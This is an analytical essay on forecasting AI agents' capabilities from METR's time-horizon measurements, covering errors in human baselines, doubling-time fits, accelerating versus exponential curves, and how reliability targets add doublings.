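METR's scale depends on how long people took to do each task, and some of those figures are clearly wrong. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task its author wrote for the suite in an easy and a hard version. METR's data lists the easy version at 18 hours and the hard one at 10. METR calculates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the expert estimates within a factor of four.

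ErnestScribbler did a reanalysis to measure how much these errors matter. METR treats each human time as exact, while ErnestScribbler accounted for uncertainty in these times when estimating the horizons, including uncertainty from having few attempts, failed attempts, and tasks that no human had completed. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, or roughly half a doubling.

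Errors of this kind affect the horizons far more than the doubling time. If METR's experts were all twice as fast as they should have been, every horizon would be half its true value. On a logarithmic chart, the whole line would move down by one doubling but keep its slope, so the doubling time would stay the same.

An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had stronger people working on the harder tasks, which would cause such an error. Suppose METR's people were typical on one-minute tasks but twice as fast as typical on 16-hour ones. That range would then cover 10.9 doublings instead of 9.9, and a trend across that range that appeared to double every seven months would really double every 6.4 months. The correction is small because it adds only one doubling to about ten. It would matter more over a short stretch of recent data.

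Other corrections lower the level. In noisy data the most extreme values are usually exaggerated, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures for them. METR estimates that correcting for this could lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%. If both that 30% reduction and ErnestScribbler's 28–47% increase applied, they would almost cancel out.

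METR thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than any of these adjustments, often a factor of two in either direction. When it left out the publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Almost all of the drop came from removing a handful of machine-learning problems that the model was unusually good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems.

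### From one kind of task to another

A trend in software tasks is useful for the game target only if AI improves in a similar way at very different kinds of work. In July 2025, METR looked for such a pattern in nine existing benchmarks. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed the slope of 0.6 and worked out which horizon would produce that score.

In programming, science questions and mathematics contests, horizons were between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter, but grew about as fast. A factor of 50 is 5.6 doublings, which would take 23 months at four months each, close to METR's estimate that these skills were about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving system, which METR assessed by a separate method, improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.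 METR found no benchmark on which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

For some kinds of work, a task's length or price is a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that slight decline would give the model a 50% horizon of over 1,000 minutes, mostly because long videos aren't much harder than short ones. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, how much the client paid had no significant connection with whether OpenAI's o1 succeeded. METR therefore left a benchmark out of its main analysis if doubling the length of a task divided the odds of success by less than 1.28 for most models.

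A critic writing in Transformer, a publication about AI, objects that these benchmarks aren't independent evidence. The critic says that many of their figures for how long tasks take humans are guesses, as some of METR's are, and that the tasks are similarly artificial. AI companies also train their models to do well on all of them, according to the critic. METR concedes much of this. One of its researchers estimated the times for a mathematics contest from the length of the exam, and timed himself on questions from another benchmark. METR also suggests that people may create benchmarks mainly in areas where they expect progress soon.

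The comparison supports exponential growth as a common pattern, but the doubling times range from about two months to 20 months. None of the nine benchmarks tested unfamiliar video games. If mastering a new game were five doublings away, it would take about ten months at the fastest rate and more than eight years at the slowest, so a forecaster needs a measurement from games to choose a rate.

### Turning 10,000 lines into hours

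The code target is more closely related to METR's tasks, but it is measured in lines and METR's tasks are measured in hours. Converting lines to hours requires assuming how fast a person writes finished code, including design, testing and repairs. The table uses two assumed speeds, chosen to give a plausible low and high figure.

| | Low conversion | High conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 50 finished lines an hour | 20 finished lines in an eight-hour day |
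| Time for 10,000 lines | 200 hours | 4,000 hours |
| In full-time work | five weeks | about two years |
| Distance beyond a 30-hour task | 2.7 doublings | 7.1 doublings |

The low figure suits an experienced programmer building a familiar kind of program, such as an ordinary website with a database. The high figure suits an unfamiliar, intricate program in which almost any bug is unacceptable, so most of the time goes into finding and fixing bugs. The two figures differ by a factor of 20, or 4.3 doublings. At METR's long-run pace of seven months per doubling, this choice alone moves the forecast by two and a half years.

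The speed must also come from people who are new to the project, because METR's experts start each task without any background, like a new employee or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on the same work. Using the speed of programmers who know their project well would therefore make the target look too close on METR's scale. The gap should be smaller for a program that takes weeks to write, because newcomers have time to learn.

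Both conversions assume that a programmer's speed stays the same as the program grows. If ten times as many lines take 16 times as long, a programmer who finishes 1,000 lines in 20 hours needs about 320 hours for 10,000, instead of 200. The conversions also treat the program as one indivisible task. If it consists of 20 separate modules of 500 lines, each module takes ten hours at 50 lines an hour. An agent would then need a horizon closer to ten hours than to 200, though all 20 modules would have to work and fit together.

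A forecaster might try to avoid these guesses by comparing AI models' results on both scales from the same period. In spring 2025, o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and Zoellner was getting about 250 lines per reply from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dividing the lines by the horizon gives 136 lines an hour, or 73 hours for 10,000 lines. Using the 1,000 lines that qumeric reported getting from an agent gives 18 hours instead. Both results are shorter than the low conversion, but they combine data from different models and include code that nobody had checked thoroughly for bugs, so they estimate how long it takes to produce 10,000 lines that mostly work.

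METR's measurements stop short of both figures in the table. Its suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relationship between human time and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks. It could flatten again, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes, which would make 200 hours closer than it looks, or it could become steeper, which would make it further away.

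## Step three: estimate the doubling time

The forecaster fits a straight line to the base-2 logarithms of several models' time horizons, plotted against the models' release dates. The doubling time is one divided by the line's slope.

### Fitting the line

The six 50% horizons in this table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 release of its enlarged task suite.

| Model | Release | Months since GPT-4 (t) | Horizon in minutes | log₂ of horizon (y) |
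|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.81 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 7.8 | 3.6 | 1.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 23.3 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 25.1 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 28.8 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 32.3 | 320 | 8.32 |

Claude Opus 4 is missing because the trend is meant to follow the leading models, and its 101-minute horizon was shorter than that of the older o3.

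The usual method, least squares, picks the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Its slope is:

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

Here t̄ and ȳ are the averages of t and y, and Σ means adding up over all the models. For these six, the numerator is 181 and the denominator is 813. The slope is therefore 0.223 doublings a month, and the doubling time is 4.5 months, or 137 days. METR's fit for models since 2023 includes a few more models and gives 131 days.

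A fit to only the four models from 2025 gives a doubling time of 3.9 months. Leaving out Claude 3.7 Sonnet as well raises the estimate to 5.1 months. One model has this much influence because the fitted line rises by only about 2.3 doublings between February and November 2025, while METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 32 to 106 minutes, is 1.7 doublings wide. An error of that size would hardly affect a fit to six years of data.

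### Which years to include

Using a later starting year made little difference when METR first published its seven-month estimate, but it made a large difference by January 2026. In the first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), the growth rate from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period.

| Published | Models | Tasks | Doubling time | Interval |
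|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | from 2019 | original suite | about 7 months | |
| January 2026 | from 2019 | original suite | 195.8 days (6.4 months) | 162–223 days |
| January 2026 | from 2019 | enlarged suite | 196.5 days (6.5 months) | |
| January 2026 | from 2023 | original suite | 165.3 days (5.4 months) | 129–211 days |
| January 2026 | from 2023 | enlarged suite | 130.8 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days |
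| January 2026 | from 2024 | original suite | 108.9 days (3.6 months) | |
| January 2026 | from 2024 | enlarged suite | 88.6 days (2.9 months) | |
| November 2026 | recent trend | suite with much longer tasks | 3.6 months | 2.1–4.9 months |

The estimates that cover all years are longer because growth was slower before 2023. The horizon doubled 6.7 times in the 49 months from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and 6.5 times in the 32 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. METR did not run the oldest models on the enlarged suite, so its figure of 196.5 days combines the older models' original horizons with new ones for later models.

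The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks, and moving to the enlarged suite shortened it by a fifth for models since 2023. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. ErnestScribbler found that uncertainty in the human times changes the doubling time by less than 10%, but that result is for a given set of tasks, so it doesn't cover this effect.

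Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) divides the years differently, putting the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but slower than the pace he had thought possible, which might have produced an eight-hour horizon by then. Reports of METR's results can also mix up the periods. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original doubling time as four months, but that is close to the later estimate for models since 2023.

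*How to game the METR plot* raises a more basic objection, that the straight line is almost a product of the method. METR assumes a logistic curve for each model and mostly adds models that it expects to advance the frontier, and developers are working to improve on just this kind of task. According to this argument, a model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the trend. The selection of models does favour a rising line, but it doesn't explain why the line is fairly straight or has a particular slope. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates aren't used to calculate the horizons, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding. If the next leading model had come out a year later with the same horizon, METR would have measured slower growth.

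A long window averages out errors in individual horizons, but it includes years when companies trained their models differently. A short window is more relevant to the near future but may depend on half a dozen models. For a forecast made in late 2026, the recent rate is the better starting point, because the interval around the November estimate excludes a doubling time of seven months. That interval only describes how precisely METR has measured the trend so far, so it doesn't allow for a future change of pace.

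### Why the earlier suite failed above 16 hours

METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours in May 2026, when it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on its chart. To find a 50% horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually fails and tasks it usually completes, and the suite's 30-hour limit was less than one doubling above 16 hours.

Suppose the suite had ten tasks of 22 hours each. With a typical slope for METR's success curve, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve 4.3 of them on average, and a model with a 32-hour horizon would solve 5.8. Doubling the horizon would therefore add one or two successes, which is about the size of the random variation between one set of ten tasks and another. Repeating the same tasks would help only a little, because a model tends to succeed or fail consistently on each one.

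Claude Opus 4.6 already had this problem at 12 hours. The 95% interval Cotra reported for it is 3.6 doublings wide, more than a year of progress at the recent rate. Adding long tasks helps. When METR increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a suite with much longer tasks, up to 200 hours of human work, or five full-time weeks. They estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold a year, with an interval of about fivefold to fiftyfold.

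*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the horizon has doubled 2.9 times since Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than a year before the update. Each doubling then took at most about four months. The comparison is rough because the two horizons come from different suites, but it agrees with METR's estimate.

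A naive extrapolation of the new trend reaches 200 hours in July 2027. Counting doublings from 40 hours gives nearly the same date, since reaching 200 hours takes log₂(200 ÷ 40) ≈ 2.3 doublings, or 8.4 months at 3.6 months each.

Few of the new long tasks have human baselines, which are measured times from people who did the tasks. Paying several experts to spend five weeks on the same task is expensive, so most of the task lengths are estimates, and errors in them could change the doubling time. Suppose the horizon appears to grow from 5 hours to 40 in 10.8 months, which is three doublings of 3.6 months each. If people would need only half the estimated time for the longest tasks, the horizon actually grew to 20 hours, which is two doublings of 5.4 months each.

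Models also did worse on the more expensive tasks, and their judgment was poorer when feedback was slow or unclear. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models are getting better at designing evaluations. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. But the ratings have no zero or unit, so we can't calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

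The estimate of 3.6 months therefore applies best to work that a program can check. Companies can train models on such work by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Such training is harder when a good result is difficult to define or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction.

### Exponential, faster or levelling off

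A straight line on a logarithmic chart assumes that every doubling takes equally long. The best-known challenge to this assumption is *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), from the *AI 2027* project, which published a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* estimated when AI would be able to do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. It started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and recent figures of 2.5 and 3.5 months.

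Lifland then gave a 45% chance that the doubling time stays constant, 45% that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each takes 10% more. Jurkovic gave the same three possibilities 50%, 40% and 10%.

Shrinking doublings have a dramatic consequence. Their total length is 4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + …, a sum that never exceeds 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, however many doublings there are. After t months the horizon is:

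15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6)

It becomes infinite when t reaches 45, in December 2028. The next table shows the 80% horizon for each shape, starting all three from 15 minutes in March 2025.

| Each doubling takes | March 2026 | December 2026 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 1.4 hours | 4 hours | 14 hours |
| the same time | 1.6 hours | 6 hours | 40 hours |
| 10% less than the last | 1.9 hours | 16 hours | 1,500 hours |

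After a year, the fastest curve is only 1.4 times as high as the slowest, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon. Less than two years later, it is more than 100 times as high. The blogger titotal objected that many curves fit the same few points but lead to very different forecasts. The authors replied and revised their work. Lifland had already updated this version of the forecast in May 2025 in response to feedback, moving his median date from 2027 to 2029 and his 80% range from 2025–2039 to 2026–2052.

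Titotal was right about the data. Lifland and Jurkovic noted that the evidence for a faster recent rate came from few data points. Their equal or nearly equal odds for two of the shapes were a judgment, because no fit to the data could determine them. Moss reached a similar conclusion in a reanalysis of METR's later data.

Lifland and Jurkovic also argued on conceptual grounds that, for people, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day projects, because someone who can plan and correct mistakes over a month can usually do so over two. In the extreme case, an AI that outperforms people at every length of task would have an infinite horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. This is a good reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth eventually if AI becomes that capable. But we can't tell from it whether growth speeds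 up at a horizon of ten hours or ten thousand, and the forecast date depends heavily on this.

Early tests were evidence against the accelerating curve. In August 2025, tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from 20 for the previous best models. A reader replied that the accelerating line in *AI 2027*'s chart reached four hours by the end of 2025, which would require at least an eightfold increase in under five months. The criticism was fair, but that line was steeper than the forecast's central assumptions. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and each later doubling 10% shorter, the horizon reaches four hours in June 2026.

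The November 2026 estimate allows a better test. By then, the shrinking curve implies a current doubling time of 2.5 months, and the constant one still implies 4.5. METR's interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months includes both, so 20 months of new data aren't enough to choose between them. The lengthening curve fits less well, because its current doubling time of 6.5 months and its average of 5.2 since March 2025 are both outside the interval. Lifland and Jurkovic's starting value of 4.5 months fits the new data much better than METR's long-run figure of seven.

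METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did. A hyperbolic curve, like a series of shrinking doublings, becomes infinite at a finite date. The result is good evidence against hyperbolic growth through the whole of that period, but weak evidence about later years, because the growth pattern could change. METR's January 2026 figures show a faster pace after 2023. A single lasting change from one steady growth rate to another would explain those figures as well as continuous acceleration would.

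METR also rejects a logistic curve for the trend, one that starts like an exponential but later levels off. It has seen no sign of growth slowing, and fitting a logistic curve to only its early part can give very different ceilings after small changes in the data. Suppose a model has a 10-hour horizon, and one curve has a ceiling of 1,000 hours while another has a ceiling of 100,000. At that point, the lower ceiling slows growth by 1% and the higher one by 0.01%, and nobody can measure either. METR is right not to fit such a curve, but for the same reason, an exponential fit can't rule out a ceiling.

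### What could change the pace

Past horizons can't settle the shape of the curve, so a forecaster has to consider what is causing the growth. One cause is spending on computing power. The computing power used to train leading models grew three- to fourfold a year, close to the 3.3-fold yearly growth in METR's long-run trend. Companies can't keep this up for long. If a training run cost $1 billion and chip prices stayed the same, six years of 3.5-fold growth would raise the cost to $1.8 trillion. Cheaper chips would only delay the problem, so growth that depends on computing power alone should slow around 2030.

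Since 2024, horizons have grown faster than this, and the main suspected cause is reinforcement learning. Some forecasters argue that its contribution will soon shrink. At first it used a tiny share of the computing power for training, so companies could increase it quickly without spending much more in total. For example, if its share rises from 1% to 50% in two years while the total grows 3.5-fold a year, the computing power for reinforcement learning grows about 25-fold a year. After that, the share can at most double, so growth falls back towards 3.5-fold a year. On this view, the doubling time should return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027.

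The logic is sound, since no share can exceed 100%, but the timing is uncertain, and the November estimate shows no return to a seven-month doubling time so far. Companies may also find better ways to use the same computing power. Even if the slowdown comes, two years of doubling every 3.5 months will have left horizons about ten times as long as doubling every seven months would have.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers examined internal information from Anthropic and estimated that progress was about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*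 (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). He also reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

Part of the estimate comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found a 1.9-fold acceleration on this index but no decisive evidence of the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

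The assessment had a large effect on the *AI 2027* team. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, or about 80% of a doubling (2^0.8 = 1.74). Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of an effect this large by November 2026 below 4%. They now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. If METR is right, their earlier forecast was too slow even though it explicitly modelled AI's contribution to research.

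The time horizons don't clearly show a twofold acceleration. METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was 2.9 months, so twice that pace would mean a doubling time of about 1.5 months, well below the November interval. One possible reason is that a line fitted through both older and newer models averages the two rates, so it reacts slowly to a recent change. Anthropic may also have accelerated more than other companies, and a point on the index may not correspond to a fixed number of doublings in the horizon. Until results from newer models resolve this, a forecaster shouldn't halve the 3.6 months, because models from the faster period have already influenced that estimate.

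Data from work inside AI companies suggests that progress on everyday tasks may be slower. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared models' 80%-success horizons on internal tasks at OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons for the same models. He estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch index. They were 33 times as long as the horizons on OpenAI's tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's. OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on METR's original suite.

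Some of this gap may come from tasks that no one could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of the internal tasks were impossible, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a typical slope for METR's success curve, this alone would make the horizon about five times shorter. Naam's comparison also depends on his conversion from the index to hours.

A constant 33-fold gap would put real work five doublings behind the benchmark, or 18 months at the recent rate, but it would not change the doubling time. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. A widening gap would mean a longer doubling time for real work, but four months is only about one doubling on METR's trend, which is too short to justify replacing the 3.6-month estimate. His case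 is stronger on the size of the gap, which affects how many doublings remain before AI reaches a target made of ordinary, messy work.

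## Step four: count the doublings, including those that reliability adds

A starting level, a target and a doubling time give a date, but only for the success rate used in the trend. METR's best-known trend uses the 50% horizon, so the July 2027 date for 200-hour tasks is for an agent that fails at half of them. Few people would say that such an agent can "reliably" write a large program, as the Marcus–Brundage bet requires, so the count must also include the doublings needed to raise the success rate.

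### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to count the doublings that reliability adds. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail during every minute of a task, where the task's length is the time a human would need. This would happen if a task were a long chain of steps and the agent could never recover from a failed one.

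If q is the chance of getting through one hour's work, the chance of getting through t hours is q^t. The 50% horizon, T₅₀, is the length at which this chance is one half, so:

success rate = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Radioactive decay follows the same law, which makes the 50% horizon a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Solving the formula for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

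horizon at p = T₅₀ × log₂(1/p)

For an 80% success rate, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. It has to double 1.6 times to reach the 50% horizon's current length, because log₂(1/0.32) = 1.6. The table lists the doublings for other success rates and converts them into waiting time, using METR's long-run doubling time of seven months and its recent one of 3.6 months.

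| Success rate | Horizon as a share of T₅₀ | Extra doublings | Wait at 7 months each | Wait at 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1.6 | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2.7 | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | 1/69 | 6.1 | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 9.4 | 66 months | 34 months |

Each additional nine beyond 99% cuts the allowed failures tenfold and requires another 3.3 doublings. The number of extra doublings is the same for a ten-minute task as for a 200-hour one, provided horizons at all success rates grow at the same pace. Kwa and colleagues found nearly the same pace at the two success rates they measured, with the 80% horizon doubling every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

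### The measured gap is wider

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR reported horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is 5.5 times the second, a gap of 2.5 doublings, while Ord's model predicts 1.6 doublings. Other AI models also have a wider gap than predicted.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 2.0 |
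| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | about 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 3.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version, May 2026 | probably 16 hours or more | 3 hours 6 minutes | at least 2.4 |

Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* reports the last 80% figure and notes that it matched the median prediction for the end of 2026, so progress was faster than that median forecast. The 50% figure in that row is inferred from the 16-hour warning that METR published with this model's results.

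These four pairs don't establish that the gap is growing, because the uncertainty Cotra reported in the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is larger than the differences between the rows. Details of the fitting also matter more than they used to. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps fitted curves from becoming too extreme. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or 0.3 doublings.

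The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may be wider on everyday work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, which suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. Naam's ratios imply an 80% horizon of 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks. These figures suggest a gap of about 3.5 doublings, although they may cover different tasks and periods. Impossible tasks would also widen the gap, because they lower the success rate at every task length.

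### Curves that fit better

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant failure rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data using the Weibull curve, which has one more adjustable number, k:

success rate = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

When k is 1, this is the original model. When k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. The analysis found values of k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6. Dividing each number of extra doublings in the earlier table by k converts it to this model. METR's logistic curve gives a third set of extra doublings, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ β, where β is the curve's slope, typically about 0.6.

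| Success rate | Constant failure rate | METR's curve, β = 0.6 | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| 99% | 6.1 | 7.7 | 10.2 |

GPT-5's gap of 2.5 doublings is between the last two columns. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before looking at the data. He reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long as METR's, a difference of 4.3 doublings, while the typical values in the table give a difference of 2.5. Either way, he is right to call 99% horizons deeply uncertain. The choice between the curves matters much less for a target of 80% or 90%.

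A value of k below 1 could mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work, or only that some tasks are harder than others, as Ord mentioned in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The risk of failure is constant within each task. Across all the tasks, the 50% horizon is three hours and the 80% horizon is 40 minutes, a gap of 2.2 doublings instead of the 1.6 expected if every task had the same constant risk. Long successful runs are mostly on easy tasks, so the risk appears to fall. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a success curve like METR's, no matter how precisely measured, cannot rule out a risk that rises during each task.

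This dispute doesn't matter to a forecaster who wants the success rate on a new, randomly chosen task, because the curve describes that rate whatever the cause. It does matter if "reliably" means succeeding repeatedly at the same task. If the failure rate is constant and the tasks are equally difficult, succeeding four times in a row is as hard as completing one task four times as long, which adds two doublings. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which the 50% horizon for four successes was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than for one, or about 1.2 doublings. Repetition adds fewer doublings than the simple model predicts because agents are so consistent on each task.

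### Why METR gives no 99% horizon

Kwa and colleagues considered their data too limited to measure horizons at very high success rates, such as 95%. According to METR, measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, and these would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is ten minutes if the failure rate is constant, under four minutes on METR's curve and 37 seconds on the Weibull curve.

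There would also be very few failures to count. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 independent tasks without a failure, and one that succeeds 98% of the time has a 13% chance. If one of the 100 tasks is broken, a perfect agent scores 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow similar trends to the two horizons it publishes. That is a reasonable guess about the pace of growth, but it doesn't give a starting level.

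### The same sum per line of code

For the code target, a forecaster can count bugs instead of hours. If each line has the same small chance b of containing a bug, a program of n lines has bn bugs on average, and its chance of having none is e^(−bn), by the earlier formula for independent bugs. For a 90% chance in 10,000 lines, bn must be 0.105. That allows one bug per 95,000 lines, or roughly one per 100,000.

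The table starts from one bug per 1,000 lines, the rate assumed earlier for human programmers. This rate is illustrative, because the true rate varies with the kind of program and nobody can count undiscovered bugs. If people leave ten times as many bugs, the target is 3.3 halvings further from the human level, or 3.3 closer if they leave a tenth as many.

| Bug rate | Halvings from the first row | Chance of no bugs in 10,000 lines | Chance of no bugs in 20,000 lines |
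|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 lines | 0 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million |
| 1 per 10,000 lines | 3.3 | 37% | 14% |
| 1 per 14,400 lines | 3.9 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 per 95,000 lines | 6.6 | 90% | 81% |
| 1 per 995,000 lines | 10.0 | 99% | 98% |

At a fixed bug rate, doubling a program's length squares its chance of having no bugs, just as doubling a task's length squares the success rate in Ord's model. A bug rate that gives a 90% chance of no bugs at 10,000 lines gives 66% at 40,000 and 43% at 80,000. Keeping the same chance at twice the length requires halving the bug rate.

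Raising the chance of no bugs from 50% to 90% again takes 2.7 halvings, and raising it from 50% to 99% takes 6.1, because this is Ord's model with lines of code in place of hours. The halvings therefore already include reliability. A forecaster who counts 6.6 halvings to reach a 90% chance of no bugs and then adds 2.7 doublings for reliability counts that requirement twice.

### When failures aren't independent

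Agents that test and repair their own work don't fit Ord's model, because one mistake no longer ruins the whole attempt. Suppose an agent's first draft has ten bugs, and its tests catch 90% of bugs. If every repair works, one bug remains on average, which saves 3.3 halvings. If one repair in five introduces a new bug, about 1.2 remain. Repair lowers the count of doublings, but running the same tests again won't find the bugs they missed. METR's agents can already run code, so their horizons include much of this benefit. A forecaster should subtract this benefit only from a starting level based on single replies, like Zoellner's 250 lines.

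People's results also suggest that repair helps. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so at a constant failure rate they would succeed on 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, which is correct for six hours.) Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, but he notes that mixing people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

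One wrong design decision can cause many bugs, so bugs are not always independent. For example, if a shop's software stores prices in whole dollars, then totals, taxes and refunds will all be wrong. Suppose such a flaw causes 50 bugs in one program out of five, and the other four programs have none. The average is ten bugs per program. If bugs were independent, that average would leave one program in 22,000 without any, but here 80% have none. Clustering therefore reduces the number of doublings needed when a forecaster starts from an average bug rate and wants a moderate success rate.

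Requiring a very high success rate can add doublings to the count. If 5% of programs have a fatal design flaw, even perfect line-by-line coding can't take the success rate above 95%. Getting to 99% requires better design decisions, which may improve at a different pace from coding.

Extra length can also make each step harder. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple arithmetic in which every step used the previous answer. In 24-step tasks, the model got every step right in 697 of 800 runs, or 87%. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step task, it got them all right in 573 runs, or 72%. At a constant failure rate per step, it would have completed all 48 steps in 76% of runs, but its success rate was already below that after the first 24.

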